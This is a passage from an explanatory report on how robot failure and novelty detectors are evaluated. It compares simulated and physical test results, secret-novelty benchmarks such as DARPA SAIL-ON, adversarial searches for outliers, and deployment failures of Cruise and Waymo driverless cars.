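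Across the hardware tests, the best candidate score in each case had a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the true negative rate) of about 74%. As in the lander tests, picking the best score afterwards makes that figure optimistic for an unforeseen condition. The team does not say whether it picked the perturbations before it finished the detector. It does report enlarging one score's network for the real robot to improve performance, so the hardware results, or at least the hardware data, influenced some of the design.

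FIPER, a detector developed by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if the camera images look unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are also unusually scattered. They calibrated it on 10 successful rollouts per physical task and tested it on 20 perturbed rollouts. In the rope task, 10 of the 20 rollouts failed: six after the team shifted the rope vertically, two after horizontal shifts and two after rotations. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.85, which with 10 failures and 10 successes means about three wrong verdicts in 20. A detection rate for rotated ropes alone would be based on two failures, so in any single run it could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

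FIPER's other physical test used the chair recordings from the Sentinel study, and its balanced accuracy was 0.96. Agia and colleagues had chosen these conditions a year before FIPER. But Römer and colleagues used results from five environments, including the chair and the rope, to help choose FIPER's settings.

### Comparing simulated and physical scores

Römer and colleagues tested several detectors in both settings. The table gives their balanced accuracy on three simulated tasks and the two physical ones. The density score is the one that performed most consistently in FAIL-Detect. Distance to clusters is again a novelty score.

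| Detector | Sorting blocks (simulated) | Stacking blocks (simulated) | Pushing a T-shape (simulated) | Rope (real) | Chair (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Density score | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Distance to clusters | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

FIPER scored higher on both physical tasks than on any simulated one. The tasks, policies and perturbations all differ, and a quarter to a half of the simulated rollouts were unperturbed while all the physical ones were perturbed, so the higher scores don't show that real failures are easier to detect. The table confirms that good results in simulation don't reliably identify the best detector for a real robot. Distance to clusters came first on stacking, but with the chair it raised an alarm almost immediately in every rollout, which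 is no better than guessing.

Changing the policy can affect a detector's performance as much as moving from simulation to hardware. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) ran the density score on one set of simulated household tasks with two policies. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53 with OpenVLA and 0.86 with π0. FIPER varied less, at 0.81 and 0.87.

Of Sentinel's two parts, STAC did worse on the real robot than in simulation, and the vision-language model did better. The version of STAC that the team used with the chair caught 93% of failures on a simulated box-closing task and 80% on the real robot, while the vision-language model caught 77% in simulation and 90% on the real robot. Agia and colleagues suggest that the model works better with real images than rendered ones because real images are closer to those it learned from. This is plausible, but one more missed chair failure would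 have lowered the model's 90% to 80%.

FAIL-Detect had nearly the same average in both settings, about 75% in simulation and 74% on hardware, again with the best score chosen for each case. In simulation, where the team raised a camera by 10 centimetres during the task, thresholds from normal rollouts still worked well. On the real arms, most scores did worse with such thresholds, a difference that would matter to an owner. The simulated test did not reveal this problem, perhaps because moving a camera disturbed the policy less than crumpling a towel did.

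### Detectors trained on failures

Other papers train their detectors on failed rollouts, as SAFECAST and Hide-and-Seek did before testing on real arms. Such a detector can learn what failure looks like on a particular task, but a good score on that task is then weaker evidence that it will catch new kinds of failure.

In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) describe a vision-language model that reports the current phase of a task, whether the robot is failing and whether it has finished. They trained the model first on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then on up to 100 labelled episodes from four tasks. They used it to supervise a pair of real robot arms that picked up a reel, passed it from one gripper to the other and placed it in a box. When the model reported a failure, the control system started a recovery routine.

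This test covered normal work without staged perturbations. The arms failed 18 times in 40 trials. RoboMonitor detected 15 of these failures and triggered no recoveries by mistake. The robot recovered from 13 of the 15 detected failures and completed 35 of the 40 trials. In a simulated tool-sorting task, RoboMonitor detected 11 of 12 failures.

The alarm was useful because it led to successful recoveries in a working system. These results are weak evidence about novelty detection, though, since reel packing was one of the training tasks. Ajith and colleagues don't list the kinds of failure that occurred, so readers can't tell which of the 18 resembled a training example.

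Ahmed, Nag and colleagues built their monitor, MIND, from features inside the policy. A network called a sparse autoencoder breaks the policy's internal activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The team names a feature, such as "gripper closing next", if a known fact about the scene or action is nearly always true when the feature is active. The monitor then learns how these features behave before a failure by training on successful and failed attempts.

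On four simulated tasks with the policy π0.5, MIND had an AUROC of 0.991. A real arm running π0.5 failed 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. MIND's AUROC fell to 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups. Both 95% intervals include 0.5, so these results are compatible with guessing. A variant of MIND that takes the highest of three scores reached 0.84 on the stove task and 0.70 on the cups.

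Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low scores to the short recordings of failure rather than the small number of attempts. To check, they reduced their simulated OpenVLA data to the same number of attempts, and the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. This supports their explanation, though more attempts would narrow the intervals.

In the cup task, the best variant caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first, where the failure came before anything the monitor had learned to recognise. All 14 failures came from one arrangement of the objects, and the team scored each attempt with a monitor trained on all the others, so the monitor always had other failures from the same arrangement to learn from.

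ReAP is designed to raise an alarm before a bad action begins. A visual detector estimates the risk in the current image, and a second network predicts how the detector's features will change if the robot carries out its proposed actions. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high. In the simulated tests with OpenVLA, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.77, slightly below FIPER's 0.81, but its alarms came much earlier. On average, they came 33% of the way through a failed rollout, compared with 81% for FIPER, when a missed failure is counted as an alarm at the end of the rollout.

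Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real arm for three tasks and report that it worked with little extra computing time. But its forecasts depend on the robot's actions having their usual effects. If the pot's handle were unexpectedly slippery, the second network might predict a secure grip because closing the gripper usually produced one in training. The visual detector would then have to detect the slip as it happened.

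### How much 18 failures can show

RoboMonitor's 15 detections out of 18 give a rate of 83%, but luck plays a large part with so few failures. An exact 95% interval, known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives the range of long-run detection rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The lower limit is the rate p at which 15 or more detections would have a probability of only 2.5%:

Σ C(18, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹⁸⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed over i = 15 to 18

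C(18, i) is the number of ways to choose i failures out of 18. The solution is p = 59%. The upper limit is 96%, the detection rate at which the probability of 15 or fewer detections is 2.5%. RoboMonitor could therefore miss as many as two failures in five or as few as one in 25.

The same calculation for the other physical tests gives equally wide intervals. For MIND, the table uses the best variant on the stove task.

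| Detector | Failures caught | 95% interval | False alarms | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonitor | 15 of 18 | 59% to 96% | 0 in 40 trials | 0% to 9% |
| Sentinel | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| MIND | 8 of 11 | 39% to 94% | 1 of 8 | 0.3% to 53% |

The detection intervals all overlap, so these results couldn't establish which detector catches the largest share of failures even if the tasks had been the same. RoboMonitor's simulated result of 11 out of 12 has an interval of 62% to 99.8%, so there is no clear evidence that it did worse on real arms.

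Narrowing the interval would take many more trials. If RoboMonitor's true detection rate is 83%, Ajith and colleagues would need about 215 failures to measure it to within five percentage points. At 18 failures per 40 trials, that would take nearly 480 trials.

Even a narrow interval would apply only to further failures of the same kinds, in the same proportions. Suppose, as an invented example, that 14 of the 18 failures were dropped reels and four were jams, and that RoboMonitor caught every dropped reel but only one jam. The total is still 15 out of 18, but the interval is 77% to 100% for dropped reels and 0.6% to 81% for jams. In a factory where most failures were jams, the overall figure of 83% would be badly misleading. The calculation gives no information about failures that never occurred in the trials, such as a reel with a torn label.

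The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If one badly placed camera caused all three misses, or one worn gripper caused most of the failures, the 18 failures provide less information than 18 independent ones would, and the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

### Combinations of changes

In real use, several conditions often change at once. A robot arm used one evening in a holiday cottage may face dim light, a different pot and a sloping table. Each change might be harmless alone, but the arm could fail when it has to find an unfamiliar handle in dim light.

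Physical tests can cover few such combinations. Suppose the coffee arm's engineers want to vary five factors: light, camera angle, pot, payload and table surface. Each factor has one normal setting and two altered ones. They plan 20 rollouts per condition, each taking three minutes including the scene reset.

| Plan | Conditions | Rollouts | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, plus one change at a time | 11 | 220 | 11 hours |
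| As above, plus every pair of changes | 51 | 1,020 | 51 hours |
| Every combination | 243 | 4,860 | 243 hours |

A sixth factor with three settings would triple the last row to 729 hours, or about 18 working weeks.

Counting rollouts also understates the work, because the engineers need failures, and better policies fail less often. In the FAIL-Detect study, pulling the towel made the policy fail in 10% of rollouts. At that rate, 20 rollouts produce two failures on average, and the engineers would need about 200 to collect 20 failures from a single condition.

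Engineers can save time by choosing each new condition based on earlier results. If the arm works well in dim light and with a heavy pot, but its movements become hesitant when the two are combined, they can run the next rollouts on similar combinations instead of working through the whole list. This finds weaknesses sooner, but it makes difficult conditions more common in the test than in ordinary use, and the search is still limited to the five factors the engineers listed.

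Testing several changes only in combination also makes it hard to tell which one caused a result. FAIL-Detect crumpled the towel and added a spatula in the same rollouts. The policy failed 21 times, so the combination was difficult for it, but the spatula may not have made any difference. The detector's alarms are just as hard to interpret, since it may have responded to a harmless spatula in rollouts that failed because of the crumpled towel.

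## Tests chosen by outsiders or by automated search

In the FAIL-Detect study, the team that built the detector also chose the crumpled towel as a test condition. Even careful developers tend to test conditions they had in mind while designing the detector. Instead, outsiders can choose the conditions and keep them secret from the developers, or a search program can look for conditions where the detector fails.

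### Secret changes to Monopoly

The US military research agency DARPA built its SAIL-ON research programme around secret tests. Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* that one group of teams wrote the novelties, while another built agents, programs that had to detect the novelties and keep performing their task. The programme sorted novelties into eight levels, from new objects to new kinds of event.

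One of the test domains was the board game Monopoly, which Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. An agent plays a series of games against three fixed opponents. The first games are normal, but after a point that the evaluators choose and do not disclose, every game contains the same novelty. The agent has to signal when it is confident that something has changed, and it can't stop to retrain.

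In one of their published examples, the expensive property Boardwalk turns lime green and becomes its own colour group, so its owner can build there without buying Park Place. A loaded die would be harder to notice because its bias shows up only over many rolls.

The evaluators used a secret library of about 45 to 50 novelties. Developers could practise on public examples. Between evaluations, the evaluators released a few of the secret novelties and scored the next round on the rest. Released novelties become development data, so the secret library shrinks unless someone adds to it.

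Kejriwal and Thomas acknowledge that the tests rely on good faith. For example, a new property might change the format of the simulator's data, and an agent could detect the new format instead of the change in the game. The evaluators also ran each agent beforehand to check that it didn't crash, and designed the simulator to make crashes unlikely. A deployed robot's detector has no such protection. An unforeseen fault could result in a malformed message that crashes the detector, which this kind of test would miss.

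*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports one agent's results in trials of 100 games, with one novelty per trial. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent signalled a change only after the novelty began, with the best result by a competing team in brackets.

| Type of novelty | Example | Easy | Medium | Hard |
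|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class (CN) | A new kind of property or action | 40% (20%) | 47% (20%) | 48% (24%) |
| Attribute (AN) | A different rent or mortgage rate | 90% (80%) | 90% (90%) | 75% (20%) |
| Representation (RN) | Properties in a different order | 52% (3%) | 32% (13%) | 32% (20%) |

The agent's design helps explain the pattern. It stores expected values for rents, dice odds and similar quantities, and compares them with what it observes. Its designers had foreseen that numbers might change, though they didn't know which ones would.

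The labels "easy" and "hard" refer to how difficult it is to keep performing well under a novelty, as Doctor and colleagues note, so they are no guide to how difficult the novelty is to detect. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won 76% of its games without novelty, but only 29% with hard class novelties. It won 82% with hard representation novelties, although it failed to detect two-thirds of those novelties.

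These scores also can't be compared with the detection rates of single rollouts. One false alarm before the novelty begins forfeits the whole trial, but afterwards the agent has many games in which to raise a correct one. Suppose a program ignores the game and raises alarms at random in 2% of games. If the novelty is equally likely to begin in any of the 100 games, this program will succeed in

average of (0.98ᵏ − 0.98¹⁰⁰) over k = 0 to 99 = 30%

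of trials, where k is the number of normal games. The 32% for representation novelties could therefore come from a cautious detector that misses most changes or from one that is little better than guessing. Reporting false alarms separately would distinguish them.

### What a secret test found in the cart-pole detector

The SAIL-ON test closest to robot control was CartPole3D, the cart-pole task with bouncing balls. The detector failed almost completely on changed relations and interactions, which exposed a mistake that its builders were unlikely to find by themselves.

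Boult and colleagues knew the names of the categories, but not the novelties in them. They expected "relations" to mean changes such as a tilted floor or different friction, and "interactions" to mean contact between the balls and the cart. They built measurements to match. After seeing the results, they suspected that the interactions were between balls. Their detector pooled the data for all the balls into one set of values, which would hide any pattern between individual balls. They planned to separate the data in later work.

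If Boult and colleagues had written their own interaction tests, they would presumably have tested collisions with the cart, and the detector might have done well.

Two versions of the detector that differed only in how they modelled normal data also performed differently on the secret test. The main version fitted a curve to the most extreme normal values of each measurement and raised no false alarms. The other assumed that every measurement follows a bell curve and raised an alarm too early in 28% of trials with changed balls and 23% of trials with changed movements. Neither version could make up for a measurement that the designers had left out.

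### Eight novelties in Angry Birds

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) applies SAIL-ON's eight levels of novelty to Angry Birds, a video game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot at pigs. It combines one novelty from each level with each of five physical situations, such as rolling or falling objects, to make 40 kinds of test. The tests are public, so developers can prepare for them.

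The table shows the share of trials in which people and two programs noticed the change without an earlier false alarm. Datalab, a planning program from an Angry Birds competition, had the highest average of the programs. The last column is for a program that shoots at random.

| Level | Change | People | Datalab | Random shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
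| Agents | A fan blows objects sideways | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Actions | An existing updraught gets stronger | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Interactions | Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Relations | The slingshot is on the other side | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Environments | Gravity is reversed | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Goals | The updraught pushes down instead of up | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
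| Events | A storm starts after the first bird dies | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

People noticed nearly every change, usually in the first changed task. But their trials included only one to four normal tasks, compared with up to 40 for the programs, so they had fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

The programs detect novelty from changes in how often they pass a task, so they are closer to failure detectors. This is why a program that shoots at random could outscore Datalab on magnetic blocks. A program can also miss a reversal of gravity if it was already failing most of its tasks, because its pass rate could not fall much further.

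Gamage and colleagues designed the tasks mainly to measure adaptation. They made sure the old solution stopped working, which they concede makes detection trivial in principle, because a program only has to detect that its usual shot fails. A test for a robot's novelty detector would need changes that the robot can survive for a while, or an alarm would come too late to be useful.

The physical situation affected results about as much as the novelty did. Datalab's average over the eight novelties ranged from 0.26 for rolling objects to 0.59 for tasks that needed a single push. Lee and Har's results for moved objects varied in the same way between groups of tasks. An outside team that picks surprising novelties but tries each in only one situation can therefore get a misleading result.

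### Disclosed and withheld novelties compared

If developers tune a detector to the novelties they know, it should do worse on withheld ones. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues scored one detector on both known and withheld novelties in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*. Their agent gathers materials and builds a pogo stick in Polycraft, a world based on the video game Minecraft.

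The detector is a network trained to compress and reconstruct small patches of normal images. A patch it reconstructs badly is probably unfamiliar, and the worst patch in an episode sets the episode's score. Goel and colleagues chose a threshold at which 95% of alarms were correct on novelties they knew about, then used the same threshold on novelties from an external team.

| | Known novelties | Withheld novelties |
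|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 66.5% | 84.9% |
| False alarm rate | 19.4% | 29.5% |

The detection rate went up. Goel and colleagues suggest that the external team's novelties were easier to see. The known set consisted of new objects, which can be small, far away or half hidden. The false alarm rate rose too, probably because the external team's normal episodes included views that were rare in the development data. This may be the more useful result for a robot's owner, since it concerns ordinary operation. It also shows that outsiders can test how well a detector recognizes normal conditions as well as how it responds to novelty.

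The comparison doesn't measure the effect of secrecy, because the two sets contained different kinds of novelty. Evaluators could measure it by writing one large set of novelties, disclosing a random half and scoring the detector on both halves. Any consistent difference would come from the disclosure.

Goel and colleagues' larger evaluation came close to this. It covered 288 novelties, 72 of which were concealed from the developers. But the published results by category pool the known and concealed novelties, so they don't show whether the concealed ones were harder.

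In the pooled results, the basic version of the agent, which reasons with explicit facts and rules, correctly detected 96% of object novelties but only 61% of changes in how other characters act and 70% of changes in their goals. Adding a learned model of the characters' usual behaviour raised the last two figures to 74% and 96%.

Even the learned model missed one change, in which a rival character became willing to trade, but only if the agent approached it first. The agent had no reason to approach a rival, so it never observed anything unusual. Similarly, a locked drawer looks the same as an unlocked one until a robot pulls the handle. A passive detector cannot catch such a change before the interaction that reveals it, whoever chooses the test.

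### How long a secret lasts

The Fishyscapes benchmark for driving renews its hidden tests to stop developers from gradually tuning to them. Every few months, its organisers paste new pictures of objects from the web into street scenes. Developers submit their programs and don't receive the hidden images. A detector can therefore face objects that nobody had selected when its developers finished it. But every round uses objects pasted into street scenes, so a team can prepare for that format, and no round includes a delayed camera image.

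Anyone can repeat a published test and check the results. In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) released 11 ready-made novelties for a simple grid world, such as a door that suddenly needs two keys. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) used NovGrid to test a detector that has no hand-set threshold. They argue that choosing a threshold by hand requires at least some implicit knowledge of the anomalies in advance. Their detector calculates a limit from a learned model at every step and raises an alarm when a new image changes that model's prediction by more than the limit.

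Without a threshold, developers have one less way to tune a detector to a public test, but they can still change the rest of its design after seeing the scores. A secret test prevents this until the results are out.

A withheld novelty can completely surprise the developers, and in that respect it is closer to an unknown unknown than anything they could choose themselves. But the people who create it know the same game and the same list of categories as the developers. How well it represents a surprise in real use depends on how similar the novelties are that the two groups would think of, and the score doesn't measure this.

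### Searching for outliers that a detector accepts

A search program can try far more conditions than a person could list. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) developed Evaluation-via-Generation, which looks for the abnormal image that a detector most confidently accepts as normal. They applied it to image detectors, not robots.

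The normal images came from CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles. The abnormal ones were photographs of house numbers or faces.

1. Build a generator g that turns a short list of numbers z into an abnormal image g(z). One generator rotates, shifts, scales and skews a real photograph, and another changes its colours. A third is a neural network that learned to produce new house numbers or faces from 64 numbers.
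2. Start from some z and compute the detector's anomaly score, f(g(z)). The search needs only this score and no access to the detector's inner workings.
3. Change z slightly at random and compute the new score. If it is lower, keep the change. If it is higher, keep the change with probability exp(−increase / T), where T is a setting called the temperature.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and save the image with the lowest score.

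Step 3 sometimes accepts a worse image so that the search doesn't get stuck. With T = 1, as in the experiments, the search accepts a one-unit increase in f 37% of the time. Over many steps, it visits each z with probability proportional to exp(−f(g(z)) / T), so it spends most of its time on images that the detector scores as normal.

Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 searches for each test and calculated the AUROC from the saved images and 10,000 normal ones. The table shows five of the detectors. The second column gives results for ordinary photographs of house numbers, with no search involved.

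| Detector | House numbers | Moved or skewed | Recoloured | Generated | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 | 0.484 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 | 0.736 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 | 0.771 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 | 0.145 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 | 0.046 |

The five detectors perform almost identically on the ordinary photographs, but their scores on generated house numbers range from 0.169 to 0.893. The search found a house number that SNGP rated as more normal than all 10,000 normal images. Mahalanobis distance accepted images with a pink or cyan tint, even though its developers' method tunes its settings on some house numbers.

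CSI was the most robust to moved and recoloured images, probably because its training used similar alterations. It also came first on generated house numbers but fell behind ATOM and outlier exposure on generated faces. So the ranking of detectors varies with the kind of outlier, even when the tests come from a search.

Detectors with similar designs tended to share weaknesses. CSI and outlier exposure, which work differently, each caught the other's worst cases. A robot that can run two detectors could benefit from such a pair, although there may still be an image that both miss. Engineers could look for one by running the search against the combined alarm.

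### A worst case is not a frequency

Outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.997 on ordinary house numbers and 0.620 after a search. The lower figure compares normal images with the worst image from each search, so it does not show that the method would do this badly on the next house numbers it is tested on.

Suppose a detector misses one in every 1,000 variations of a fault. A search program that tried 2,000 variations at random would have an 86% chance of finding at least one miss (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰), and a guided search would usually find one sooner. The engineers would then have a real failure, but they couldn't tell from the search result alone whether it is this rare or occurs every evening when the sun is low.

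The search can also find only what the generator can produce. If the generator can change only the light and colours in the coffee arm's kitchen, the search will never produce a slipping handle. Engineers must also check that the generated cases are abnormal. A slightly altered kitchen may still be an ordinary kitchen, and a detector that accepts it has made no mistake. This problem does not arise with house numbers, because they never become CIFAR-10 animals, however the generator distorts them.

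Within those limits, a search can find weaknesses that a fixed set of tests misses. A team that tested only on the ordinary house numbers would have had no reason to prefer CSI to Mahalanobis distance, or to suspect a problem with pink images.

### Searching for robot failures

Most automated searches in robotics test the policy rather than its detector. Embodied red teaming (Karnik et al., 2024) uses a vision-language model to write varied instructions for a robot and looks for ones that make its policy fail. RoboMD trains a search program by trial and error to choose scene changes that cause failures.

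*Predictive Red Teaming* edits images of normal scenes to show new conditions, such as different lighting, and predicts a policy's success from a novelty detector's alarms on the edited images. This saves robot time, but if the detector misses a harmful change, the method will wrongly predict that the policy can cope with it. Finding such misses requires a physical test.

Engineers can still use failures from any of these searches to test a detector, by replaying the failed rollouts and counting how many raise an alarm. But a search that looks only for policy failures may mostly find obvious ones, such as a dropped pot, that any detector would catch.

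To find the dangerous cases directly, the search must look for rollouts that fail and whose highest anomaly score before the failure stays below the threshold. For the coffee arm, the program could vary the light, the pot's weight and the camera delay in simulation, discard successful rollouts, and move towards failures with lower and lower scores. Yoon and colleagues suggest extending their method to detectors of robot collisions, which would be a similar problem.

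Such a search needs a simulator or a large set of recordings. Yoon and colleagues tried about ten million images in each test (5,000 searches of 2,000 steps). At three minutes per rollout, the same number of attempts on a real arm would take 57 years. Engineers could instead search in simulation and repeat only the worst few dozen cases on the arm, to see which also occur with real materials and cameras.

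The engineers can use those cases to improve the detector and then run the search again on the new version with little extra work, whereas a secret library needs people to think of new entries. But the second search covers the same light levels, weights and delays as the first, so even if it finds nothing, the detector may still have weaknesses outside them.

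## Failures met in deployment

A deployed robot also meets conditions that no tester or search program chose, and records of its failures can show what the test plans left out. Driverless cars have the fullest public record, partly because companies in the United States must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

### How ISO 21448 sorts scenarios

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard that separates known from unknown risks, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a working camera may fail to detect a pedestrian in fog. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the standard's four areas. The examples here are for the coffee arm.

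| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a cup of a tested size | Area 2: dim light, in which tests have shown that the arm spills |
| Unknown | Area 4: an untested tablecloth that makes no difference | Area 3: a condition that nobody has thought of and that makes the arm spill |

Engineers are supposed to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios by looking for them, for instance by varying conditions in simulation and driving on real roads. When they find one, they change the system until the risk is acceptable. They must also show statistically that the risk from the scenarios they haven't found is low enough.

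Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) add in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that, before release, the manufacturer must define a process for monitoring its vehicles in use, because new hazards can be discovered then. They also note that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Engineers can therefore find and fix many hazardous scenarios without making the car much safer, if those scenarios are rare or mild.

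### A pedestrian trapped under a Cruise car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from an investigation Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The taxi's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the other car are consistent with a collision, but its software does not consider one |
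| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, and immediate braking would still avoid her |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her along |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the taxi begins to slow |
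| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

This sequence of events was unusual, even though driverless taxis routinely encounter pedestrians, crossings and cars in the next lane. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the taxi could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact, which suggests they had not planned for it.

According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman is more critical, because the taxi had tracked the pedestrian as she stopped in a traffic lane with a car approaching. To slow down at that point, its software only needed to treat her position as dangerous, without foreseeing the whole sequence.

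The taxi never identified the trapped person, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. It stopped because a separate monitor detected that it was not moving as intended. Without that monitor, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The monitor responded to a condition that its makers apparently had not foreseen, because the condition disturbed something it measured, but it did so four seconds after the dragging began.

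According to NHTSA, Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The recall describes the problem as a wrong response after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground, so the unforeseen event had become a known hazard.

### Waymo's test list and the San Francisco power cut

The safety report by Waymo (2020), Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, lists 47 skills the company tests, 28 of them recommended by NHTSA. They include responding to school buses, work zones, unexpected road closures and police directing traffic. None concerns a person trapped under the car. Waymo calls the list illustrative, so it may have tested other conditions too.

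The list gives power cuts as an example of "unanticipated lighting conditions". In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut.

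Sometimes, however, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service. Stanford CIS points out that some of the stationary cars were blocking one another, a problem that is hard to solve if the software and remote staff treat each car separately.

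In these cases the cars detected their own uncertainty and raised the equivalent of an alarm, but the failure came afterwards. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 100 cars send a request at once, the last ones wait two and a half minutes. A better novelty detector would not fix this delay, and a test with one car and one dark traffic signal would not reveal it.

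### Recalls for conditions on the list

School buses are also on Waymo's list, and its cars could recognise them. But after a software release in August 2025, some cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing lights drove on before the lights went off. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, but the release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the way.

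A novelty detector might well have raised no alarm, since a stopped school bus is a familiar sight. The fault was in how two parts of the software interacted. According to Tech Brew (2026), such encounters are too common to count as edge cases, the industry's term for rare or unusual situations.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

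Waymo issued four more recalls between May and November 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway construction. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the two November recalls applied to all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

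| Recall | What happened | On the 2020 list? | Did the cars detect the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, May | An empty car met impassable water on a 40 mph road and drove on slowly | Rainstorms, but not floods | Yes |
| Freeway construction, July | Cars passed ramp closure signs six times in Phoenix, and seven cars drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area | Yes | Not in Phoenix; in the Bay Area, cars missed the work zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both |
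| Closed freeway lanes, November | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving | Yes | Unclear |
| Police directing traffic, November | A car followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed | Yes, but not an obstructed officer | Unclear |

The fix in the construction recall was also not enough. Waymo finished updating its cars on 29 June. In November, California's regulator barred them from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

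Nearly all these failures involved a type of condition that Waymo had foreseen. But the items on its list are broad, so a match doesn't show that Waymo had tested the particular case. "Road closures" covers both a barrier across an empty street and a few cones beside fast traffic. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a stop sign in a construction worker's hand calls for different behaviour from one on a fixed pole.

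Recalls are also a selective record of failures. Companies issue them for defects they can describe and expect to recur, so a strange event that happened once may never lead to a recall.

Other robots will meet different surprises from cars. A kitchen arm's failures, for example, will more often involve grip and contact, which car records hardly cover. They are also less likely to become public, since no police officer or passer-by is watching. But some causes of the car failures also apply to other robots. An update can make any robot's previously safe behaviour unsafe, and any fleet that relies on remote staff can overwhelm them.

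### If most surprises are rare

Each recall deals with one type of failure, which works well if there are only a few types, each fairly common. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn that dangerous scenarios may have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a huge number of rare events make up much of the risk. Finding enough of them before release could cost more than any company can afford, even if it has fixed every known hazard.

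In an earlier presentation, Koopman (2018) illustrates the problem with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Engineers test for a billion miles and then fix every kind of surprise they saw.

| | Few common kinds | Many rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of each kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
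| Average occurrences of each kind during testing | 10 | 0.01 |
| Miles between surprises before the fixes | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | about 22 billion | 1.01 million |

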